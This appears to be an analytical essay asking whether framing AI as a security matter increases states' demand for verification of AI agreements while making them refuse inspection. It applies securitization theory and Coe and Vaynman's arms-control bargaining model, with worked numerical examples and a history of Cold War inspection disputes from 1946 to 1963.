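# Does treating AI as a security matter raise demand for verification while blocking inspection?

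## The argument and what would count for or against it

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. The parties are usually rivals, so each wants a way to check whether the others are complying. Methods range from satellite photographs to visits by foreign inspectors. Researchers now ask whether states could agree on similar limits for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and how compliance could be checked. Meanwhile, major powers increasingly see the most capable AI models as a national security priority, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

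According to one argument, a government that presents a technology as a matter of national security or survival (security framing, for short) wants more assurance about its rival, because a broken promise could now be fatal. It also becomes less willing to let the rival's inspectors in, because anything they see could now help an enemy. If both claims are true, security framing causes both the demand for proof and the refusal to supply it, and limits on AI get harder to agree on as governments take AI more seriously.

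The pattern is familiar from arms control. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how parties that regard each other as enemies want a high level of verifiability, because even a small or unintentional violation can look dangerous, but also want as little intrusion as possible into their own military affairs. These wishes usually conflict, because a party can expect access to the others only if it accepts the same access at home. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) applies the term to AI.

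The UNIDIR handbook traces both the demand for verification and the resistance to inspection to enmity and mistrust, whereas the argument about AI traces them to security framing. A government can mistrust a rival for decades without declaring any particular technology a matter of survival, so evidence that enemies resist inspection does not yet show that security framing increases their resistance.

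### Checking an agreement

Four terms recur in this subject, and a lease with a no-smoking clause illustrates them. Verification is judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement, as when the landlord concludes that the tenant has not smoked. Monitoring is gathering that evidence, for instance by reading a smoke detector's log. In an on-site inspection, the landlord enters the flat and checks for the smell of smoke. National technical means are the ways a state can gather evidence by itself from outside, as when the landlord watches the windows from the public pavement.

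States monitor each other from a distance with satellites, seismographs and signals intelligence. UNIDIR notes that the term for these tools, "national technical means", is also a euphemism for everything a country's intelligence services can find out. States use these means for many purposes besides checking treaties, so negotiators have tended to avoid defining the term. Inspectors on the ground can see more, which is a problem because inspectors who visit a base to examine one weapon will pass others that no treaty covers. Some treaties therefore provide for managed access, meaning rules that let the host shield sensitive items unrelated to compliance, for example by draping a shroud over a machine or switching off certain computers.

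No monitoring system catches every violation, so the handbook's test is whether monitoring has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant one early enough for the other side to respond. This test explains why treating AI as a security matter would raise demand for verification, since worse consequences from cheating require earlier and more certain detection. By this logic, a government that comes to believe a rival's secret AI project could decide its fate should no longer be satisfied with observing from outside.

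### What an AI limit would restrict, and what checking it could expose

An agreement might forbid any training run (the process that produces a model) above a set amount of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply in data centers. Or it might forbid a type of research, such as work on models that automate AI research. Some proposals combine several restrictions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause the development of stronger models from 2035 to 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training happens only in audited facilities, and both sides make their research transparent.

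Some of these restrictions are easier to check than others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board favours monitoring compute because it is physical, measurable and concentrated in large sites, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. It also judges that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliably to another party. An inspector checking a cap on compute has something to count, but one checking a ban on a line of research has much less to go on and might have to read notes and question staff.

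A government that admitted inspectors would have three main things to fear for:

- **Model weights**, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model.
- **Data centers.** The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity could give away other strategically sensitive information. Location may also matter to an attacker. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, describes one proposal to deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening the infrastructure behind it. To a government facing such a threat, a site list drawn up for inspectors is also a list of targets.
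- **Research**, meaning the methods by which a laboratory gets more out of the same chips. In Gan's model a country six months behind the leader draws 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan chose the inputs to fit a scenario, so the figure is not an estimate for any real country, but it gives a sense of what a leader might think it was handing over.

How much a state exposes therefore depends on what it agrees to and how the other side checks compliance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) reaches a similar view of joint safety research. It weighs the risk that such research advances dangerous capabilities, gives away sensitive information or creates openings for harm, and concludes that work on verification mechanisms may be one suitable area for cooperation.

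### How a technology becomes a security matter

Scholars of international relations have a theory about the effects of framing an issue as a security matter, a process they call securitization. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

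Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built this into a full framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) summarises the three steps of a successful securitization: somebody identifies an existential threat, emergency action follows, and the actor breaks free of rules that would otherwise bind. A leader who argues that "if we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant" has made a securitizing move, but the move succeeds only when an audience accepts that the leader may go beyond the normal rules. Anybody can make the move in principle, but in practice it takes power and standing, so it is mostly made by political leaders and senior officials.

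Suppose a president tells the legislature that falling behind in AI would end the country's independence, and asks for authority to classify private research. The speech is a securitizing move, but the securitization is complete only if the legislators grant that authority.

A security claim naturally leads to calls for secrecy, because it asserts that a hostile party is looking for a way to do harm, and information would help that party. Secrecy also lets a government avoid argument at home. Kirk and McDonald (2021), in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, list less transparent decision-making and the bypassing of democratic deliberation among the standing worries of scholars in this field. *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, by Roe, reports a related charge by the theorist Claudia Aradau, that securitization entrenches fast-track decisions and creates categories of enemies. Her charge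 fits the argument about inspection fairly well, because a government that has cast its rival as an enemy will want proof of the rival's conduct, while officials used to deciding in secret will be reluctant to let foreigners inspect their own.

But this extends the theory, which mainly concerns how a government escapes its own domestic rules. Security framing could also make inspection easier. Letting a rival's officers walk through a weapons plant is a drastic departure from normal practice, and a government might need an emergency to justify it. Much depends on what the leader names as the threat. Inspectors look like spies if the danger is that the rival gets ahead, but more like protection if the danger is the technology itself, because it might escape control or bring on a ruinous war. Hatz cites work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on the years 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic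 bomb led people to seriously consider schemes of international control that would normally have seemed naive. The schemes failed, but we would not expect them to have been taken seriously if security framing only ever made cooperation harder.

### Four questions for every case

The same questions apply to a treaty on battleships and to a proposal about data centers:

1. Did the government treat the technology as a security matter?
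2. Did its demand for assurance about the rival rise?
3. Who refused entry, and for what stated reason?
4. What finally satisfied the demand for assurance, or failed to satisfy it?

The strongest evidence for the argument would be a case in which a government starts to treat a technology as a security matter, demands stricter verification than before, and turns inspectors away because of what they might learn. It would count against the argument if demand for verification did not rise. This could happen if security framing persuades a government to reject all limits, since a state that intends to race has little reason to ask how anyone would police a halt. It would also count against the argument if governments admitted inspectors when the stakes were highest, or if outside monitoring proved sufficient, making inspectors unnecessary.

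Official statements are imperfect evidence on the second and third questions. A government may demand inspections to embarrass a rival that it expects to refuse them. UNIDIR warns of this kind of abuse with challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects another of a violation, though it adds that in practice parties had not abused them. Stated reasons for a refusal deserve the same caution, since "national security" is an acceptable reason for a government to give whatever its real motive.

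### Why the effect of framing is hard to isolate

Governments nearly always treat weapons as security matters. Because this hardly varies across arms control cases, it cannot explain why some governments admitted inspectors and others kept them out.

Even among technologies that governments already regard as vital, the harm they expect from exposure varies. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and accepted each other's inspectors, although those missiles had always been a security matter. Cases like this can test whether fear of exposure leads governments to refuse inspection. They cannot show that calling a technology a security matter creates that fear, because a missile factory holds secrets however leaders describe it.

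A cleaner test would compare similar measures under different framings. Kirk and McDonald did this for the COVID-19 pandemic. They started with the national lockdowns and border closures that Britain, Australia and New Zealand adopted in March 2020, then examined the prime ministers' statements from 16 to 30 March, looking in particular for the words "security" and "threat". The measures were alike, but the justifications differed considerably. The New Zealand case suggests that a government can take extraordinary steps without the language of security, so such steps can't be assumed to result from it. The comparison covers only three similar democracies over two weeks, and none of the measures involved foreign inspectors. A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva makes the broader criticism that securitization theory describes a process but falls well short of a fully specified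 causal theory.

AI may offer some of the variation that weapons lack, because it developed largely as a commercial technology before governments framed it as a security matter. One could compare the verification governments asked for and the inspection they refused before and after that change. But the models were also improving over those years, and better models are more worth hiding, however governments frame them.

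A refusal of inspection could look just like the one the argument predicts but have any of four other causes. Companies may want to protect commercial secrets; UNIDIR records industry's fears of losing proprietary information, of bad publicity and of the cost of hosting a visit. Rulers may be guarding their hold on power, and Wæver points out that they can easily use the language of security for self-serving ends. A government may be cheating, or it may see no benefit in the limit. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues consider a multilateral AI agreement unlikely until the major powers share some understanding of what they would gain from collective restraint.

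The table sets out observations that would help to tell these apart.

| Reason for refusing inspectors | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Fear of exposing security secrets | The government accepts the limit, and accepts entry once the rules shield the secrets |
| Commercial secrecy | Companies lead the objections, and confidentiality rules satisfy them |
| Regime survival | The objections continue even when inspectors would see nothing of technical value |
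| Hidden cheating | Archives, defectors or later inspections reveal a violation |
| No shared interest in limits | The government rejects the limit even when nobody asks to enter |

Fear of exposure and hidden cheating are the hardest explanations to tell apart when a state refuses inspection. UNIDIR observes that a strong verification system puts off both states that do not mean to honour a treaty and states that fear the intrusion. It adds that other states may read a refused challenge inspection as an admission of guilt. With AI, commercial secrecy adds a complication, because a company may guard its model weights as its most valuable property while its government guards the same weights as a strategic asset.

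## A bargaining model of inspection

A state can refuse inspectors even when it is willing to keep the agreement they would check. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this with a mathematical model of two states bargaining over weapons. They test the model on Iraq, the interwar years, and the Cold War.

Coe and Vaynman start by observing that arming, like war, is an expensive way to pursue a dispute. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on its militaries in 2016, and rivals who can foresee where an arms race will leave them could agree on that outcome and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect it, and they ask why states so often refuse to do so.

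### The players and their choices

In the model, state A does the monitoring and state B might arm. The two are dividing up some disputed issues, worth 1 in total in each period. A period runs like this:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers a division of the disputed issues. The costly action could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike, because all are expensive ways for A to protect its position.
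2. B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to try to arm. An attempt may succeed or fail, and a success becomes public at once, because B gains bargaining power by revealing it.
4. If B tried and failed, A may or may not detect the attempt before making its next offer. A never gets a false alarm.

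| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\delta$ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today (less than 1) |
| $k$ | What one attempt to arm costs B |
| $\lambda$ | The chance that an attempt succeeds |
| $\tau_c$, $\tau_o$ | The chance that A detects an attempt when B is closed, and when B is open |
| $W_c^A$, $W_c^B$ | What conflict is worth to A and to B if B has stayed closed |
| $W_o^A$, $W_o^B$ | What conflict is worth to each if B has been open |
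| $W_n^B$ | What conflict is worth to B once it is newly armed |
| $V_c^A$, $V_c^B$ | What each side can expect if they make no deal |

Since each period is worth 1, and later periods count for less, the whole game is worth $1/(1-\delta)$.

Openness raises A's chance of detecting an attempt to arm, but it may also help A and hurt B in a conflict. This is the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or pick out targets, and even a voluntary report can let A infer something that B left out. So $W_o^A$ may be higher than $W_c^A$, and $W_o^B$ lower than $W_c^B$.

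### What happens without a deal

Coe and Vaynman consider only cases where B would arm if nothing stopped it, which requires the cost to be less than the expected gain, $k < \delta\lambda(W_n^B - W_c^B)$. In their Proposition 1, if there is no deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race.

B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. It has no need to hide that it is arming, since A already knows that B will arm, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix. An outsider can therefore infer very little about whether a state is cheating from the fact that it stays closed.

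### Closed deals

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A rewards it with better offers. If A catches B cheating, the rewards stop. A closed deal is one in which B admits nobody, and A relies on what it can find out from outside. Proposition 2 gives the condition for one to exist:

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,[W_n^B-V_c^B]$$

Here $S = 1/(1-\delta) - V_c^A - V_c^B$ is the surplus, meaning the value that the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict.

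The right-hand side is B's expected gain from one secret attempt to arm. B succeeds with probability $\lambda$, improves its position from $V_c^B$ to $W_n^B$, and pays $k$ for trying. The left-hand side is B's expected loss. A can offer B at most the whole surplus $S$, because anything more would leave A better off with no deal. B loses that reward if the attempt comes to light, which happens if it succeeds (probability $\lambda$) or if it fails and A detects it (probability $\tau_c(1-\lambda)$). The deal holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain.

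Under Corollary 1, a closed deal will occur if and only if outside monitoring is good enough relative to B's temptation to cheat. B is more tempted when it could arm quickly or when arming would make a large difference. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring if it promises to build no nuclear weapons than if it promises to stop at a hundred, because a few secret weapons matter more when there are supposed to be none. By the same logic, a complete ban on some kind of AI system might need closer monitoring than a cap that leaves both sides with strong models.

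### Open deals

If outside monitoring falls short, B can supplement it by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting on itself. Proposition 3 sets two conditions for such an open deal. One ensures that B would not cheat behind the inspectors' backs:

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_o(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,[W_n^B-V_p^B]$$

This cheating condition has the same form as Proposition 2, with the higher detection chance $\tau_o$ in place of $\tau_c$. But if A has learned enough from inspection to prefer conflict to its no-deal position ($W_o^A > V_c^A$), it will punish cheating by attacking while B is still exposed, so the punishment values $V_p^A$ and $V_p^B$ are $W_o^A$ and $W_o^B$. Otherwise they are $V_c^A$ and $V_c^B$, as before. The surplus becomes $S = 1/(1-\delta) - V_p^A - V_p^B$.

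The other condition concerns breaking the deal in plain sight:

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta\,[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B]\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

A could use what its inspectors have learned and start a conflict in the next period, an option worth $\delta W_o^A$ today. B could expel the inspectors and arm, which costs $k$ and leads to $W_n^B$ if the attempt succeeds or $V_c^B$ if it fails. The current period is worth 1 and has already been divided. A deal has to give each side at least what it could get by walking away. If these amounts add up to more than the game is worth, no division will keep both sides in the deal.

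Now suppose inspection reveals only whether B is complying. Conflict is then worth the same whether B is open or closed, and the walking-away condition reduces to $V_c^A + V_c^B \le 1/(1-\delta)$. This is always true, since without a deal the two states together cannot receive more than the total available. Only the cheating condition remains, and B can satisfy it by opening up further without making itself less secure. So a deal is always possible, and detection never has to be perfect (Corollary 2).

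In the model, perfect monitoring makes a deal possible however tempting cheating is. Suppose B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A would be slow to respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of the attempt at once and respond no more slowly than it would have without a deal. The deal therefore leaves A no weaker, and both sides save the cost of the race in the meantime. If the model is right, high stakes alone do not make arms control impossible.

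Corollary 3 reintroduces exposure, so openness has a minimum, below which B would cheat, and a maximum, above which A would exploit what it sees. When outside monitoring is inadequate, an open deal exists only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. The appendix extends the result to two states that both arm and monitor. There is no deal if the trade-off between verification and exposure is too severe for either state.

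### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for any real pair of states. Let $\delta = 0.9$, so the whole game is worth 10. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.2. While B is closed, conflict is worth 5 to A and 3 to B, so fighting would destroy 2. Once B is newly armed, conflict is worth 8 to it. A can detect nothing from outside.

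With these numbers, having no deal leads to conflict. B would need about 4.79 to keep bargaining while it armed, and A would need 5, which together exceed the 9.64 left after the expected cost of B's arming. A closed deal is not possible either, because a secret attempt to arm would gain B 0.8 and put only 0.36 at risk. To make a closed deal possible, A would need a chance of about 0.31 of detecting the attempt from outside.

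So B considers inspectors. Let $\tau$ be the chance that they detect an attempt, and let this openness add $s\tau$ to A's value from conflict and take the same amount from B's. The number $s$ measures how much harm inspection does for a given chance of detection. With $s = 2$, Proposition 3 gives:

- cheating condition: $0.36 + 1.44\tau \ge 0.8 + 0.36\tau$, so $\tau$ must be at least 0.41
- walking-away condition: $9 + 1.8\tau \le 10$, so $\tau$ can be at most 0.56

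When $\tau = 0.5$, A could now get 6 by exploiting what it has learned, and B could get about 3.89 by expelling the inspectors and arming. These add up to about 9.89, just under the 10 available. A settlement that gives A 6.05 and B 3.95 would therefore hold, and both would do better than the 5 and 3 they would get from conflict.

With $s = 3$, A could get 6.5 at the same level of openness. The two sides would then need a total of 10.39, which is more than any settlement could provide. The table gives the limits for several cases.

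| Case | Openness needed | Openness tolerable | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure ($s=0$) | 0.31 | No limit | Yes |
| Moderate exposure ($s=2$) | 0.41 | 0.56 | Yes |
| High exposure ($s=3$) | 0.49 | 0.37 | No |
| Moderate exposure, bigger prize ($s=2$, $W_n^B=9$) | 0.57 | 0.46 | No |
| No exposure, bigger prize ($s=0$, $W_n^B=9$) | 0.43 | No limit | Yes |
| High exposure, costlier arming ($s=3$, $k=0.3$) | 0.27 | 0.44 | Yes |

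### Where security framing could enter

Coe and Vaynman do not model framing, so applying their model to the argument about AI requires interpretation. But both of the argument's claims, that treating AI as a security matter raises demand for verification and that it leads to refusal of inspection, fit naturally into the model.

The demand claim concerns the prize from cheating. A government that comes to believe AI will decide its survival will think a rival has more to gain from a secret breakthrough. In the example, this raises $W_n^B$ from 8 to 9 and the openness needed from 0.41 to 0.57. The refusal claim concerns the harm from exposure. A government that comes to see its rival as a mortal enemy will think the rival could do more damage with anything it learns, which raises $s$ from 2 to 3 and lowers the openness the government can tolerate from 0.56 to 0.37.

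But each change moves both limits. When the prize is bigger, B has more reason to throw the inspectors out and race, so the tolerable openness falls as well. When exposure is more harmful, A needs a larger share to resist exploiting what it sees. That leaves less to reward B for complying, so the needed openness rises. In this example, either change is enough to end the deal.

The bigger prize blocks the deal only because inspection exposes more than whether a rival is complying. Without that extra exposure, the bigger prize raises the openness needed from 0.31 to 0.43, and the deal survives. Rising demand for verification therefore need not block an AI agreement if inspectors can learn whether a rival is complying and very little else.

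Fear of the technology itself has the opposite effect, because a state that builds it in secret also endangers itself. We can treat this as a higher cost of arming, $k$. In the last row of the table, raising $k$ from 0.1 to 0.3 restores a deal that high exposure had ruled out.

Published models of an AI race disagree about whether a state would be tempted to cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* treats a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task, as a "trust dilemma". In its illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and racing alone is worth 2, so a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 before subtracting the cost of monitoring and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, so each state is tempted. Both sets of numbers are assumptions, and the underlying disagreement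 is about whether a government would expect to be safe after winning.

### What makes inspection more or less revealing

In reality, $s$ depends on what an agreement limits and on what else the inspected state keeps nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible bans. To check a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for a small activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing, which would expose far more unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the Iran nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where explosives testing had reportedly taken place.

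How much an inspection reveals also depends on the type of state. Inspections reveal more where the army runs the relevant sites and also protects the regime than where civilian firms own the sites and the press already reports on most things.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, measure the technological side of this in two ways. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see. They count the exposure of trade secrets as a harm of inspection, since a rival could use them to gain economic power. They examined 24 weapons technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those that were both hard to distinguish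 and widely integrated, such as drones and cyber weapons. They call this combination the "dead zone".

*The Manhattan Trap* puts AI in general in much the same position, but is more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects. Such a project would need the very largest data centers, which are easy to tell apart from those used for most civilian AI work, and nothing in the economy would yet depend on it. A state could reduce the exposure further by keeping its training clusters away from the chips that run military AI. The paper concedes that this case weakens if developers can spread training across many sites or need much less compute.

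Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, is less confident that the secrets would be so easy to separate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US–China agreement to declare and monitor large training runs. The same cluster might serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces. An inspector who only wanted to know the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are.

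### The assumptions behind the result

Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know every number in the model. The only thing A cannot observe directly is whether B is trying to arm. But real governments may disagree about how much an inspection would reveal. If B thinks $s$ is 3 and A thinks it is 2, A will believe it has made a reasonable offer and may take B's refusal as a sign that B is trying to arm.

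Governments may also be unsure how badly a rival wants to cheat. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, studies this uncertainty using about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. When a government is sure that its rival will cheat, it signs no agreement. If political upheaval in the rival country makes the government less sure, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with extensive monitoring.

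A government's demand for inspection may be strongest when it is unsure whether its rival would keep an agreement. If treating AI as a security matter convinces the government that its rival would act in bad faith, that demand could fall rather than rise, because the government would no longer want an agreement at all.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although many scholars see domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because the trade-off is usually severe. Each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks, so the hawks stay opposed to an agreement.

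That is a good answer for hawks who sincerely want better monitoring, but it works less well for opponents who want no agreement at all. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that scientists can estimate how likely a monitoring system is to catch a violation, but politicians decide how much remaining risk to accept. Opponents can present every imaginable method of evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Vaynman's own book also now gives domestic politics an independent role, since changes inside a rival state create the uncertainty.

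Treating B as one actor is a further problem with AI. Laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would carry out much of the monitoring, and as Daley notes, they have different secrets and incentives. An agreement could benefit a country as a whole but harm the company whose research it exposes.

Perhaps the model's most important assumption is that there is always a surplus to share. Conflict always destroys value, and the states can divide the disputed issues in any proportion, so some offer would always compensate B for holding back. Daley doubts that this must be true of AI. If a large lead would bring lasting dominance, the leader may have no reason to join a system that warns its rival, and verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that when more is at stake, a state must be offered more to hold back, but some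 offer would still be enough. Their assumptions don't cover whether a rival could offer anything comparable to lasting dominance and keep offering it for years.

They also acknowledge not capturing the cost of limiting civilian activity. Between the wars, the great powers could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, but that would have done enormous damage to their economies. Similarly, a cap on all large data centers might be easier to check from outside than a cap on certain training runs, but it would also restrict a great deal of useful computing.

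Finally, the model's parameters stay constant until B succeeds in arming. Gan's model suggests that they would change during a pause in AI development. Chips would keep accumulating, so the later a state broke the pause, the faster it would catch up with the frontier. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, $\lambda$ would rise. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.25 in the worked example with $s = 2$, the openness needed becomes 0.64 and the tolerable maximum becomes 0.43, so an agreement that was sound when the states signed it no longer holds.

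Gan also counts the resources that monitoring uses, which Coe and Vaynman treat as negligible. In Gan's main example, the pause is sustainable until about month 19, and halving the resources needed for monitoring extends this to about month 32. But Gan leaves out the harm from exposure, which Coe and Vaynman include. The parties to an actual AI agreement would have to bear both that harm and the burden of monitoring.

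### Three ways to ease the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that should make the trade-off milder, and present them as predictions for later research to test.

**A trusted third party.** An outside body could inspect B and tell A only whether B is complying. In the example, this would bring $s$ close to 0 and remove the upper limit on openness. But A has to trust the body to report cheating, and B has to trust it to keep everything else secret. B may also fear that A's spies will infiltrate the body, as US spies reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

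If better sensing from outside lets A see enough without B's help, the two can make a closed deal and avoid inspection altogether. Coe and Vaynman suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping partly explain why most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. In the example, a 0.31 chance of detection from outside would be enough, whereas inspectors would need a 0.41 chance with moderate exposure, because part of what they learn helps A in a conflict.

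However, Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that technology which improves monitoring does not always make agreements easier to reach. Daley gives a reason that applies to AI. Software that can detect a forbidden training run in a stream of data could also infer from the same data how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could store the data and learn more from it later with better tools. In the model, this would both improve detection and raise $s$, so it could make agreement easier or harder.

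**More open societies.** States can learn more about an open society without its cooperation, so two open rivals should find it easier to reach a deal than two closed ones. The interests of an open state and a closed one diverge. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, which led it to favour inspections while the Soviet Union resisted them. For AI, much would depend on how open the laboratories are, since companies in a country with a free press can still guard their methods closely.

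## Inspection demands and refusals from the Baruch Plan to the test ban, 1946–1963

Between 1946 and 1963 the United States repeatedly demanded inspection, and the Soviet Union usually refused it. This is roughly what the bargaining model predicts for an open society and a closed one. But declassified documents show that American officials feared inspectors too, and that some expected Soviet refusals and found them useful.

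### Atomic control and Open Skies, 1946–1959

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and send inspectors to look for secret work. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The plan went beyond inspection because the US government's consultants were certain that inspection and regulation alone would fail.

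Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Americans saw a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture, while the Soviets saw inspection without disarmament as espionage.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would be exposed. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would survey Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was still working on a bomb of its own. It was, and it tested one in 1949. A government would have rejected Baruch's plan whether it feared exposure or simply wanted the bomb, so the Soviet refusal is weak evidence for either motive.

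American officials soon had to consider the risk that inspection posed to their own secrets. In 1951 the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* examined a scheme in which the United States and the Soviet Union would declare all their forces and weapons in phases, and inspectors would check the declarations. The CIA was convinced that the Soviet Union would join in bad faith. Even so, in a passage that Coe and Vaynman quote, it reasoned that more frequent and less restricted inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but put more American secrets at risk.

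The CIA therefore wanted inspectors to count weapons and check their types and sizes, but not to study how they performed. Research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons would be off limits. The agency accepted that these rules would also limit what the United States learned. Because the Soviets already knew far more about America than Americans knew about them, the agency expected the United States to gain more from the early phases. It was much less confident about the later phases and saw a "grave danger" that the Soviet Union would turn the system to its advantage.

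The United States, Britain and France proposed a scheme of phased disclosure at the UN that November, and the Soviet Union rejected it within the month. At least one part of the American government had serious doubts about a type of inspection its diplomats were publicly requesting.

Eisenhower's Open Skies offer of 1955 would have let each superpower photograph the other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union replied that the flights would be used for spying. The Americans would have learned more from them than the Soviets, for the reason the CIA had given. From 1956 the United States flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission, and it later used satellites, which did not need permission.

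Soviet diplomats described the trade-off in a 1959 disarmament proposal to the UN General Assembly. They acknowledged that foreign inspectors would need access to military sites, but feared that rivals could use the information against a country that had not yet finished disarming. They proposed tying inspection to disarmament, so that inspectors would gain more access as weapons were eliminated. This would have protected the inspected country, but it offered the least assurance at the start, when both sides still had most of their weapons.

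In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in one place, Antarctica, under the Antarctic Treaty. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspection there posed no threat to Soviet military secrets. They take Soviet acceptance as evidence that the Soviets did not object to inspection on principle or because it was unfamiliar.

### What a seismograph could not settle

A ban on nuclear tests seemed a more modest goal than disarmament, and fallout had made it popular. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of 65 declassified American documents with commentary. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a ban.

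Underground tests were the main difficulty in verifying a test ban. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but an underground test can trap most of its debris in the rock, so distant observers have to rely on seismographs. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so every seismograph should first record a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so some seismographs first record a push and others a pull. When the event is small, background vibration can hide this first movement, and observers then can't tell whether they have detected an explosion or an earthquake.

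The Geneva experts thought about 170 control posts could deal with 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). They did not settle who would staff the posts or how the controlling body would decide that an event needed an on-site inspection. Still, their report was encouraging enough for the three nuclear powers to stop testing and begin negotiating that autumn.

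After a series of American underground tests in 1958, the US Air Force office that tracked foreign weapons concluded that small earthquakes were more common and harder to identify than the experts had assumed. In July 1959 the president's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told Eisenhower that catching small tests might require inspecting about 1,715 seismic events in the Soviet Union a year. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests "appeared impossible".

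But the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and American secrecy helped this error inflate the demand for inspection by the United States. Soviet scientists challenged the figures, and some Air Force scientists had doubts, but according to Burr and Montford the work was so highly classified that nobody found the error for several years.

### What an inspection would have involved

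The chief American negotiator, Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, described the procedure that the United States and Britain wanted:

1. Seismic stations in the Soviet Union, with Soviet staff and international supervisors, record a shock that they cannot identify.
2. The executive officer of an international commission certifies the event as unidentified.
3. The officer appoints a team, and the host country has no right to refuse it.

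The team would then search the area for signs of a test, such as drilling, disturbed ground or radioactivity. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying during the journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place and could search a limited area around it.

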